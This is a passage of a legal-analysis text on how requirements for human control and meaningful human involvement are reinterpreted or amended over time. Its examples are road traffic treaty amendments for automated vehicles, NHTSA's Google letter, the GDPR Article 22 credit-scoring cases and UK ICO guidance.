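For practice to establish an agreed reading, the Commission requires a common understanding that the parties are aware of and accept. Not all of them have to act, since a party's silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances called for a reaction. The Commission is stricter about readings from expert treaty bodies, and does not presume that a silent party has accepted them.

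These conditions are hard to meet for weapons. If a future treaty required human control, a state could cite as subsequent practice the decades in which missile-defence crews have mostly pressed "yes" or "no" when a machine suggested an action. It would have to show that other parties knew how the crews worked and accepted this as compliance with the treaty. Armed forces keep much of this secret, so another government's silence may only mean that it did not know. Practice from before the treaty would be evidence of the baseline rather than of subsequent practice, since nobody was yet applying the treaty.

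A critic can cite the presumption to argue that habit alone cannot delete a requirement, but a state whose practice has changed greatly can also cite it to present the change as interpretation. Suppose every party to the imagined weapons treaty came to accept that a commander's approval of a month-long campaign was "human judgment" over each strike in it. A court would then have to decide whether the words could have that meaning or whether the parties had replaced them, and the Commission's presumption would favour the first answer.

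### The living instrument and the death penalty

The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than most courts in updating the meaning of a text. *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978) concerned a 15-year-old on the Isle of Man sentenced to three strokes of the birch for assault. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, prohibits "degrading" punishment. The judges called the convention "a living instrument" that they must interpret "in the light of present-day conditions", and held that the birching was degrading. This reading bound governments to more than many of them had probably expected in 1950, when corporal punishment was still common.

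In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989) the same court refused to take the doctrine a step further and read Article 3 as banning capital punishment everywhere, though most of Western Europe had given it up by then. Jens Soering, a German held in England, faced extradition to Virginia on murder charges that could carry a death sentence. Article 2 of the convention expressly permitted executions after a conviction, and in 1983 states had drawn up an optional protocol to abolish the death penalty in peacetime, which each could join when it was ready. The judges inferred that governments meant to make this change by amending the text. Soering still won, because the judges found that the long wait on death row would itself be inhuman or degrading in his case.

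The refusal lasted about twenty years. In *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. United Kingdom* (2010), the court noted that all but two member states had signed a later protocol banning the death penalty in all circumstances, and that states consistently observed a moratorium. It called this "strongly indicative" that Article 2 "has been amended", although the printed text still permitted execution. The court had accepted something very close to amendment by practice, eight years before the Commission said that possibility was not generally recognised.

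Drafters can learn from the two death-penalty cases that an optional amendment may hold interpretation back while few states have joined it, because it is evidence that states thought the existing text insufficient. Once nearly all have joined, it becomes evidence that the old text has lost its force. Weapons law has no court like Strasbourg's to draw either inference about human-control standards, so governments would mostly be arguing with each other.

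### The driver in road traffic law

Road traffic law had a human-control standard long before anyone used the phrase, and that standard has since been both interpreted and amended. Article 8 of the Geneva *Convention on Road Traffic* (1949) provides that every vehicle "shall have a driver" and that drivers "shall at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". Article 8 of the Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) imposes nearly the same duties, and Article 13 adds that drivers must have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Both treaties define a driver as a person who drives.

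The original requirement is unusually clear that a person must be able to control the vehicle for as long as it moves. The drafters were thinking of motorists, cyclists and people with cattle. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Road Traffic* records that Norway joined the 1968 convention in 1985 with a reservation to the duty of control in Article 8(5), although automation was almost certainly not the reason.

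Difficulties arose well before driverless cars. In March 2010 the UN working party on road safety set up a small expert group to clarify what "permanent control" by the driver meant. GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the Working Party on Road Traffic Safety* (2010) summarises a discussion that June in which the British representative said that new vehicle-control technology was essential for safety but warned that it might conflict with a strict interpretation of the duty. A system that brakes by itself before a collision may save a life, but it is unclear whether the driver controls the car while it brakes.

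States dealt with this by amending the treaty. Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy proposed adding a paragraph 5*bis* to Article 8. The text, published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad as *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer*, covers "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven". Such a system counts as compatible with the duty of control if it meets international technical rules for vehicles or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The UN circulated the proposal on 23 September 2014, and the amendment entered into force on 23 March 2016.

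The first of these two conditions accepts compliance with a technical rule in place of a driver's ability to control the system, much as in a lifecycle reading of a weapons standard. It does not mention an override. But the amendment did not change the requirement that every vehicle have a driver.

### The letter to Google

While that amendment was pending, Google wrote to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on 12 November 2015 to ask how vehicle safety standards applied to its planned cars, which had no steering wheel or pedals and would have no human driver. The United States belongs to the 1949 convention and not the 1968 one, but Google's question was about domestic standards. These refer to the driver constantly, for instance in specifying where to put a control or a mirror.

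NHTSA (2016) replied on 4 February, less than three months later. Its regulations defined a driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system". The agency reasoned that nobody in Google's car could fit that definition because no occupant could steer. It concluded that the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", namely the self-driving system.

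Google asked NHTSA to interpret "driver" as the software in some provisions and as the person in the left front seat in others. NHTSA generally refused to switch between the two, because the person in that seat could not drive the car. It did allow Google to place some information for passengers on the left side, where people were used to finding it.

The new reading worked for some standards but not others. Controls that had to be within the driver's reach now only had to be operable by the software, and NHTSA agreed that no standard expressly required a steering wheel. A rear-view image could go to the software as sensor data, but the agency had no test of whether the software was as well informed as a human with mirrors, and it would not treat the car as compliant without one. The brake standard was even less flexible because it required "a foot control", and NHTSA observed that the software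 has neither feet nor hands. Google would have to seek an exemption or wait for the agency to change the rule.

NHTSA also said that an interpretation may clarify a term or draw finer lines than the regulation does, but may not make a substantive change or adopt a position that is "irreconcilable with" existing provisions. The agency's central reading, which treated software as the driver, comes close to breaking this rule, because the regulation defined a driver as an occupant seated behind the steering controls. The better conclusion may have been that Google's car had no driver under that definition. NHTSA seems to have recognized the problem, since it said it would consider updating the definition through rulemaking.

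IndustryWeek's *Google car could be its own driver* reports that Anthony Foxx, the US transportation secretary, called the interpretation "significant" but added that manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met federal safety standards. The letter applied only to the design Google had described, and NHTSA could revoke it if new facts emerged.

### Why states amended the convention anyway

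The reasoning about "comercio" could also have supported an evolving meaning of "driver" in the conventions, since "driver" is a generic term in treaties without an end date. Officials also explored an agreed reading. In 2017 they had a draft "common understanding" on automated driving under both conventions, which appears in the documents for GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2017). If all the parties had adopted it, it could have counted as a subsequent agreement under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

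The parties to the 1968 convention chose to amend it again. Eight governments, including those of France, Russia and Sweden, proposed a new Article 34*bis* in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). Their stated aim was "greater levels of legal certainty". The UN's road safety forum adopted it that September. Germany, which had co-sponsored the earlier amendment, abstained, according to UNECE's *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2020).

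Under UNECE's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2020), the requirement that a moving vehicle have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while the vehicle uses an automated driving system. The system must comply with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on its use. It must also perform all the real-time tasks of driving, such as steering and monitoring the road. The article has effect only in the country whose rules apply.

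The new article entered into force on 14 July 2022. The convention's procedure made this fairly easy because it counts silence as consent. An amendment passes unless at least a third of the parties reject it or call for a conference within twelve months, and it takes effect six months later, except for parties that objected. The 1949 convention instead requires two-thirds of the parties to actively accept a change. The United Nations' *Proposition d'amendement aux articles 8 et 22* (2015) records that Austria, Belgium, France and Italy tried to amend that treaty's duty of control too.

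In the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021), the British government maintained that both conventions were already flexible enough for automated vehicles and called the 2022 amendment "merely clarificatory". This view is more relaxed than the British representative's warning in 2010, but that warning was about a strict interpretation, which he did not endorse.

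Even if the British view was right, there was reason to amend the convention, partly because one government's reading does not bind the others. A carmaker could not safely build a business on Britain's interpretation if a court in another country might hold that a driver must be a person. Article 52 of the convention allows states to take such disputes to the International Court of Justice, but about twenty of the 91 parties, including Russia, Sweden and Turkey, have opted out, so waiting for a judgment would have been a poor way to settle the question.

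Amendment could also do things that interpretation could not. If "driver" had come to include software, the change would presumably have applied in every country that was party to the convention. Article 34*bis* instead lets Sweden count an approved system as satisfying the driver requirement on Swedish roads without obliging its neighbours to do the same. It also adds conditions about technical rules and domestic law that no plausible reading of "driver" contains.

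The 1949 convention still has no article equivalent to the amendment, so an opponent of driverless cars could apply the *Soering* argument to it: if states needed new text to allow cars without human drivers under one treaty, the similar words of the other must forbid them. Britain could point to its memorandum, which describes both treaties as already flexible enough. The United States and Canada told the 2020 meeting that automated vehicles did not need a new convention, which is consistent with the British view but does not establish it.

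The requirement has continued to change since the formal amendment in 2022. Article 8 of the 1968 convention still says that a vehicle "shall have a driver", so the 2022 change isn't visible from that article alone. Whether a vehicle meets the requirement now depends on technical regulations and national laws that governments can revise without amending the convention. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case for their systems. In a country that applies the regulation, the quality of that safety case can now help determine whether an empty car legally has a driver.

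## Tracing reinterpretation by courts

Suppose a claimant sues a benefits agency, and the judge rules that a caseworker who approves a hundred names at once has not decided anything. To show that this ruling changed the rule's meaning, a critic would need to compare it with an earlier reading of the same words.

The first step in the comparison is to copy out the exact words in dispute and check whether a legislature changed them between rulings. The second is to put the rulings in date order. The third is to record what a human had to do to comply after each ruling. Summaries tend to leave this out, and a judgment can add a good deal about transparency or damages without changing it. It also helps to note which facts the judges assumed, because a later court may refuse to assume them.

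Courts have issued a long line of rulings on credit scoring under wording that has barely changed. The key words in Article 22(1) of the GDPR are "decision based solely on automated processing". The EU's 1995 data protection directive used nearly the same words, and Germany had adopted them in its own data protection act.

### The German ruling of 2014

The line of cases starts with SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, which sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to pay. According to Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2014), a woman's car finance at first fell through because SCHUFA gave out incorrect information. She sued to find out how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

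Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against her on 28 January 2014. SCHUFA had to disclose the personal data that went into the score, but the judges let it keep the two other items at issue as trade secrets. The law firm Hunton identifies these as the weight of each factor and the make-up of the reference groups.

The court also considered scoring an automated decision only if the body responsible for the decision acted exclusively on the score, with no further substantive check. The restriction did not apply if the score was merely the basis on which a human took the final decision. After this ruling, a bank employee had to look at the application and take the final decision, but SCHUFA did not need to involve a human.

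### SCHUFA in the EU's highest court

The next claimant, whom the court papers call OQ, failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. Both answers were in line with the 2014 ruling. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. OQ challenged the rejection before the Wiesbaden Administrative Court, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

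The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) answered on 7 December 2023. It divided Article 22(1) into three conditions: the existence of a decision, automated processing as its only basis, and a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under its preamble a decision "may include a measure". With that support, the judges read the word broadly and concluded that a calculated score could be a decision. The second condition was easily met because a computer had produced the score. For the third, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low.

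The German judges had asked whether a human acted between the computer's calculation and the refusal. The Luxembourg judges placed the decision earlier, before any human had acted. They still considered the bank employee's role, but only as evidence of how closely the bank followed the score.

The Court's main argument for treating the score itself as an automated decision was about purpose. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, since SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. She could not usefully demand one from the bank either, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. Both companies would have escaped the article by splitting the work between them. This argument seems stronger for the right to an explanation than for the prohibition on automated decisions. Legislators could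 have closed the information gap by ordering agencies to explain their scores, without treating each score as a decision that needs a special justification. But the GDPR attaches the right to this information to automated decisions, so the Court could not easily grant the right without also applying the prohibition.

The ruling left two ways to comply, and both involve a human. A lender can have its staff weigh other evidence, so that the score does not settle the outcome. Otherwise, the agency must fit within one of the exceptions in Article 22 and offer safeguards that at least let people get a human to intervene, give their own view and challenge the result.

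The test may be weaker in the English text of the judgment than in the German, which was the language of the case. In English, a score counts if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In German, the lender's choice must depend on the score "maßgeblich", which is closer to "decisively". Elsewhere the English text refers to a "determining role". A lender that gives the score a good deal of weight, but often lends despite a poor one, might meet the first description but not the other two.

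Article 22's protection grew without an amendment, in the sense that its wording was the same in 2023 as in 2016, but an activity that a regulator had left alone in 2020 now needed an exception to be lawful. SCHUFA could add that the legislators kept the old directive's words in 2016, two years after Germany's highest civil court had read them narrowly. That is weak evidence that the original meaning was narrow, because one national court's reading does not establish what the EU's legislators meant. There was also no earlier EU reading to overturn. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, more than five years after the article began to apply.

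### What the agency has to explain

A dispute over a mobile phone contract then called the 2014 ruling on trade secrets into question. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

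In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step satisfies this. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer in the case how far different personal data would have changed her result. A Vienna court's expert had thought she should receive the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

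Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but they must hand the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests case by case. A national law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. German judges can therefore no longer refuse access on grounds of secrecy alone, although the formula itself may well stay secret.

This gives the customer specific grounds for objecting when a human reviews a decision, though it does not require humans to make or review more decisions. A reviewer will find it much harder to dismiss an objection that one mistaken entry lowered the score by a stated amount than an objection that "the score is wrong."

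### How national courts have applied and limited SCHUFA

The Court of Justice of the European Union had accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks nearly always followed the credit score. In later cases someone had to prove this, and rejected applicants cannot see how a bank makes its decisions.

In a notice of 3 February 2025 that it intended to dismiss an appeal, Munich's higher regional court, OLG München (2025), put the burden on the applicant. It accepted that a score can be a decision, but only where the lender's choice depends decisively on it, which national courts must examine in each case. It asked whether the person deciding still had any choice or discretion, or whether anything besides the score could influence the outcome. The judges doubted that most loan decisions depend decisively on the score, because German law obliges lenders to consider matters such as income and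 assets.

The weakness in that reasoning is that a legal duty to look at income is evidence of what bank staff should do, whereas the Wiesbaden finding was about what banks did. An employee may be free to depart from the score but almost never do so. That employee's refusals could fall outside Article 22 under the Munich question about discretion, but would probably fall within it under a test based on results. However, the claimant had made the court's task easy by seeking a general ban on automated scores about him without identifying any refusal that rested on one.

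Other rulings were similar. In April 2025, a regional court held that the person affected must prove the score's influence and that a refusal alone does not prove it (LG München II, 2025). That July, another panel of the higher court denied an injunction because it found no specific decision based on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

The regional court in Bamberg, Bavaria, was more willing to draw inferences. In March 2025 it found that the Schufa score was clearly a determining criterion, partly because lenders pay for it and partly because of banks' letters, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. The court did not require the score to be the only reason for a refusal.

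LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) followed a month later. The claimant had applied for loans of around €2,500 to €3,000 from several banks, all of which refused. The agency replied that its contracts forbade customers to process the score automatically. The judge presumed that companies that pay for a score rely on it, unless the agency proved otherwise. The judge reasoned that in mass lending it would be highly unusual for anyone to review a refusal after a bad score, though large loans might be different. The contractual ban did not help the agency because it offered no evidence of how its customers actually decided.

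The claimant won €3,000 in damages and an explanation of the scores behind 19 enquiries. The agency had to state, for each item of data, what the score would have been without it. This turned the suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into a precise order, although the judge still required the claimant to show that a company had turned her down.

These courts agreed on what Article 22 means but disagreed about who has to prove human involvement. Under the Bayreuth presumption, an agency or lender has to show that a human did some real work, whereas under the Munich approach the customer has to show that no human did. This difference has large practical effects because most customers will fail to prove their case, but someone who compared only the courts' statements of the test would miss it.

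Administrative courts have mostly dealt with the duty to explain scores. On 19 November 2025, the Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had not adequately explained a score of 85.96% to a consumer whose loan application failed, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. In Austria, a party argued before the supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), that it should not have to explain a score merely because the score might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have favoured an automated decision. The court restated the SCHUFA test, under which the profiling must decisively guide what a third party does.

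On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four SCHUFA cases, which a court in Dresden must now hear again, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Hesse reports in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) that SCHUFA need not disclose anything further for now, but that the judges strengthened consumers' position on proof. The deciding factor is whether a company makes its contract decision depend decisively on the score, as Nicolas explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026).

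In 2014 the same court had applied the rule only when a lender relied "exclusively" on the score. Now the lender need only rely on it "decisively", so a bank employee's signature no longer keeps a score outside the rule if the score in effect determined the decision. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, observes that the rulings drew little attention because SCHUFA was already replacing its old scoring model, and warns against dismissing them as outdated. A planned German provision on scoring might still change when the rule applies, although the industry association Bitkom (2026) complained in February that the draft would not bring legal certainty.

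### Human review at Uber

The credit cases offer little guidance on what a reviewer must do, because the score was complete before any human saw it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed the reviewer's role directly on 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged suspected fraud. The drivers argued that the deactivations were solely automated decisions.

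Uber replied that a specialist risk team investigated the signals, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated anyone. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021 and found enough human involvement. Uber lost on appeal because it had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, or that their work had a real influence on the result. The appeal judges regarded the human involvement as little more than symbolic. In a second judgment that day, they required Uber to explain automated systems that matched drivers with passengers and set fares.

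The text and the deactivations were the same in 2021 and 2023, so these rulings are easier to compare than the credit cases, which span the GDPR's replacement of the earlier law. In 2021 a company could comply by describing a procedure in which humans took part, but by 2023 it had to prove that competent people could and did affect the outcome. Part of the difference comes from how the two courts assessed Uber's evidence, so a new reading of "solely" doesn't explain all of it. Data protection authorities had also been warning against token review since before the GDPR took effect.

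A second signature did not help Uber and would probably not help the benefits agency. If two caseworkers approved every batch of a hundred names, the agency would still have to show what each knew about the claimants and how often they changed anything.

### Loomis and the advisory score

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so defendants have to rely on broader rights. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. The judge received a presentence report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores put Loomis at high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

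In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing violated due process. He said he could not test the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret, and that the scores described groups when he had a right to an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider a score, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required reports with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, for instance that the method was secret and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

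A human judge therefore had to read the warnings, weigh other factors and give reasons. Formally, this is more than the German court had required of a bank employee in 2014, but it is easier to satisfy than the SCHUFA test because nobody has to examine how much the score affected the decision. The trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the higher court accepted that. Judges can usually find other reasons for a sentence they have already chosen, and a warning about a tool's flaws does not specify how far to discount its result.

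Two justices had reservations. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider a score but not rely on it, which is close to the distinction European courts now draw. Justice Shirley Abrahamson was troubled by how little the court understood about how COMPAS worked.

In Loomis, the state's highest court declined to adopt the stricter rule the defendant wanted and added some modest safeguards. The court had never ruled on such risk scores before, so the decision did not lower an established requirement.

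### Pintarich and the decision nobody made

An Australian case also tested the meaning of "decision". Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 a tax officer entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter saying he could settle the debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest, by the end of January. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed the interest.

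The law allowed the tax commissioner to waive interest, so the outcome depended on whether the letter was a decision to waive it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court held that it was not. They followed an earlier account under which a decision generally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter met the second requirement but not the first, because the officer had never considered waiving the interest.

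Justice Duncan Kerr, dissenting, wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", because technology has changed how officials decide, and some or all of the work can now take place without human thought. An authorised officer had deliberately produced the letter as part of the job, and any reasonable person who received it would have believed that the tax office had made a decision. Kerr also warned that the majority's approach, which makes a decision depend on what an official was thinking, would let an authority disown its own letters by producing evidence that no citizen could have known about.

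The majority's best answer is that parliament gave the power to waive interest to the commissioner, who can delegate it to officers, not to a letter template. On Kerr's view, a programming error could waive millions in tax. But the tax office chose the template and was better placed than Pintarich to catch the mistake, so it is hard to see why he should have borne the cost.

The majority's definition allowed the tax office to send a letter that nobody had thought about and then not be bound by it, but for other claimants the same definition could require more human involvement. Someone who received an automated refusal of benefits could argue that it had no legal effect because no official had reached a conclusion. Under Kerr's definition the refusal would be a decision, and the claimant would need some other rule to challenge it. The SCHUFA judges, like Kerr, were willing to treat a machine's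 output as a decision, but they had such a rule in Article 22.

Kerr was also the only one of the three who proposed to change the meaning of the word, and he lost.

### The direction of the cases

The table puts the main rulings in order and compares each with what came before it.

| Ruling | Words in dispute | What a human had to do | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2014 | Automated decision | Take the final decision after some check | First ruling in the line |
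| *Loomis*, 2016 | Due process | Read warnings and give independent reasons | No earlier ruling by that court; modest new limits |
| *Pintarich*, 2018 | Decision | Reach a conclusion | Unchanged |
| Uber, April 2023 | Solely automated | Have a real and provable influence | Stricter |
| SCHUFA, December 2023 | Decision | Keep the score from settling the outcome, or intervene on request | Stricter |
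| Dun & Bradstreet, 2025 | Meaningful information about the logic | Nothing new, but the company must explain | Stricter on explanation only |
| Germany, October 2026 | Automated decision | Keep the score from settling the outcome | Stricter than 2014 |

Courts in Europe are demanding more of humans, though the Munich rulings have done the most to slow this trend. Neither of the other two courts relaxed a requirement it had previously imposed.

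These cases are few and unrepresentative. The two Luxembourg judgments both concern credit agencies, and most of the later German rulings are about SCHUFA alone. The Uber judgments come from one appeal court on one day. The courts in *Loomis* and *Pintarich* interpreted different laws from those in the European cases, so their decisions cannot confirm or refute a trend in the meaning of Article 22. Claimants also tend to be people harmed by automated decisions, and they ask for more human involvement. Hardly anyone sues because human review took too long, so courts have few occasions to loosen a standard even if they are inclined to.

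## Tracing reinterpretation by regulators

Unlike a court, which has to wait for someone to sue, a regulator can publish its reading of a rule before anyone breaks it, and can revise that reading later. If a data protection authority announced that nobody can review a hundred claims at once, the benefits agency would probably stop approving refusals in batches, even if no claimant had gone to court.

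Guidance is in some ways easier to trace than case law, because successive versions tend to cover the same questions in the same order. But a reader comparing them can easily mistake a new sentence for a new requirement, or miss a change in the law between two versions.

### The European guidelines of 2018

The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, explained Article 22 of the GDPR before it began to apply. Its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) start by reading "based solely" on automated processing literally, to mean that no human takes part in the decision. On that reading alone, any human signature would exempt a decision from the article.

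The authorities then wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for instance by having someone routinely apply machine-generated profiles without influencing the result. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far humans are involved and at what stage.

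Article 22 contains none of these conditions. The authorities also read the article as a general prohibition on solely automated decisions, although its wording, a "right not to be subject to" them, could mean that a company may automate until somebody objects. This reading also favoured the individual, and the authorities argued for it more fully. They pointed to the GDPR's preamble, which says such decisions "should be allowed" in certain cases, and inferred that the law otherwise forbids them. The EU's highest court took the same view in SCHUFA.

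*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the working party, endorsed the guidelines on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The guidelines are therefore better evidence of the GDPR's baseline meaning than of a later departure from it, although they show what regulators thought rather than what legislators intended.

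Fines can give a regulator's reading more force. In August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber over complaints from 171 French drivers. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the authority's findings that, between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions "first". On that view, Uber could not comply by letting software block a driver and having an employee look at the complaint afterwards. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, so a court may still reject the authority's findings.

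### Comparing versions line by line

As with judgments, the first step is to establish the exact words and their dates, and to note which versions are drafts. The next is to match sentences across versions and mark each one as kept, added, reworded or deleted.

Small rewordings can change what a reviewer is expected to do. In October 2017 the European authorities wanted a reviewer to consider all the available inputs and outputs. Four months later they asked for all the relevant data. Under the new wording, a reviewer can skip thousands of trivial data points that the system processed, but should consider relevant evidence that never went into it, such as a letter from the claimant.

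The table makes a longer comparison, setting the European guidelines beside two documents from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO passages on "solely" automated decisions come from *Automated decision-making and profiling* (2022) and its draft replacement, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

| | European guidelines, 2018 | ICO, 2022 | ICO draft, 2026 |
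|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Has authority and competence to change the decision | Has discretion to alter it | Has discretion and authority, and suitable training |
| Material | All the relevant data | The system's result, which the reviewer weighs up and interprets | The relevant data and factors behind the decision |
| Timing | Organisation records the stage | Before the decision is applied | Before the decision is applied, while it can still change |
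| Spot checks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not sufficient |
| Designing the system | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Records | Degree and stage of involvement | Not mentioned | How the human was involved |

The rule on spot checks is the most demanding addition. In 2022, a company that reviewed one in twenty rejected job applicants could have argued that its process included humans. Under the ICO's draft, the decisions about the other nineteen had no meaningful human involvement. The ICO also rejects a lifecycle reading for data protection, which would count designers' work as human involvement. Its reason is that designers work long before any decision about a particular person and cannot directly alter it.

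The choice between "must" and "should" also matters. In ICO guidance, "must" normally marks a legal duty and "should" marks what the regulator expects. The draft uses "must" for the timing of the review but "should" for the reviewer's training and authority.

Comparing only these two versions would exaggerate how much is new. The 2022 passage does not mention the reviewer's competence, but in April 2019 the ICO had already listed "authority and competence" to go against the system among its key messages. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a discussion of recruitment, the ICO maintains that the new provisions clarify a position from its earlier guidance. This is fair for token review but less convincing for spot checks.

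Both versions of the guidance describe a manager who reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness, and in both the ICO concludes that a human made the decision. This part of the new draft omits an example of automated decision-making that the ICO gave in 2022, an exam board that marks multiple-choice papers against preset pass marks. In the draft, the ICO says that a system makes no decision of its own when it only applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts.

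The exam board might therefore now fall outside the rules. So might a benefits system that refuses everyone with savings above a fixed limit, although the ICO still includes systems that assess entitlement by profiling. The draft sets higher expectations for human reviewers, but its narrower interpretation of "decision" may reduce the number of cases that need a reviewer.

The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft until 29 May. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, so the final wording may differ.

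### What the UK Act changed

The two ICO versions also explain different laws. The 2022 version covered Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which Britain had inherited from the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A(1)(a), a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if "there is no meaningful human ...". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

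Regulators had used the word "meaningful" to explain the old law. Parliament then wrote the word into the new law, and regulators now have to explain it again. Because the statute itself changed, the ICO's draft is not a pure reinterpretation, even where it goes further than the old guidance.

The same Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process would therefore avoid that label even if the officer who could have intervened never looked at the file. Parliament's use of different wording here supports reading "meaningful human involvement" as requiring more than an opportunity to intervene.

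However, failing the test now has milder consequences. The old Article 22 allowed solely automated decisions with significant effects only under listed exceptions. The new articles generally permit them, provided the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the shift, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

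If the benefits agency were British, its batches would almost certainly fail the ICO's draft test. These articles would then allow the agency to accept that its refusals are automated and continue making them with the four safeguards in place, unless the claims involved sensitive data. The agency's own rule that a human must decide would still apply. The test for "meaningful human involvement" became stricter between 2018 and 2026, but organisations also had less need to pass it, which someone following only that phrase would miss.

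### The minister's power to define involvement

Article 22D(1) lets the Secretary of State make regulations under which "there is, or is not, to be taken to be meaningful human involvement" in a decision, "in cases described in the regulations". The minister could provide that a review of less than two minutes is never meaningful, or that a caseworker who approves a batch of a hundred names is meaningfully involved in every refusal. The words "to be taken to be" make this power wider than a regulator's or a court's, because the minister can treat involvement as meaningful even if few people would ordinarily call it that.

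The Act protects the safeguards better than it protects the definition. Under Article 22D(3), the minister may add to the four safeguards or specify measures that do not satisfy them, but may not amend the article that contains them. The safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. If a regulation classed batch approval as meaningful human involvement, the agency's refusals would no longer count as solely automated, and claimants would lose all four safeguards without any change to the list.

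The regulations are subject to the affirmative resolution procedure, so both Houses of Parliament must approve the minister's draft before it becomes law. Members can debate the draft but normally cannot amend it, and they very rarely reject one. A court could still strike down regulations that exceeded the minister's power, but a power to say what "is, or is not" meaningful is so broad that few regulations would exceed it.

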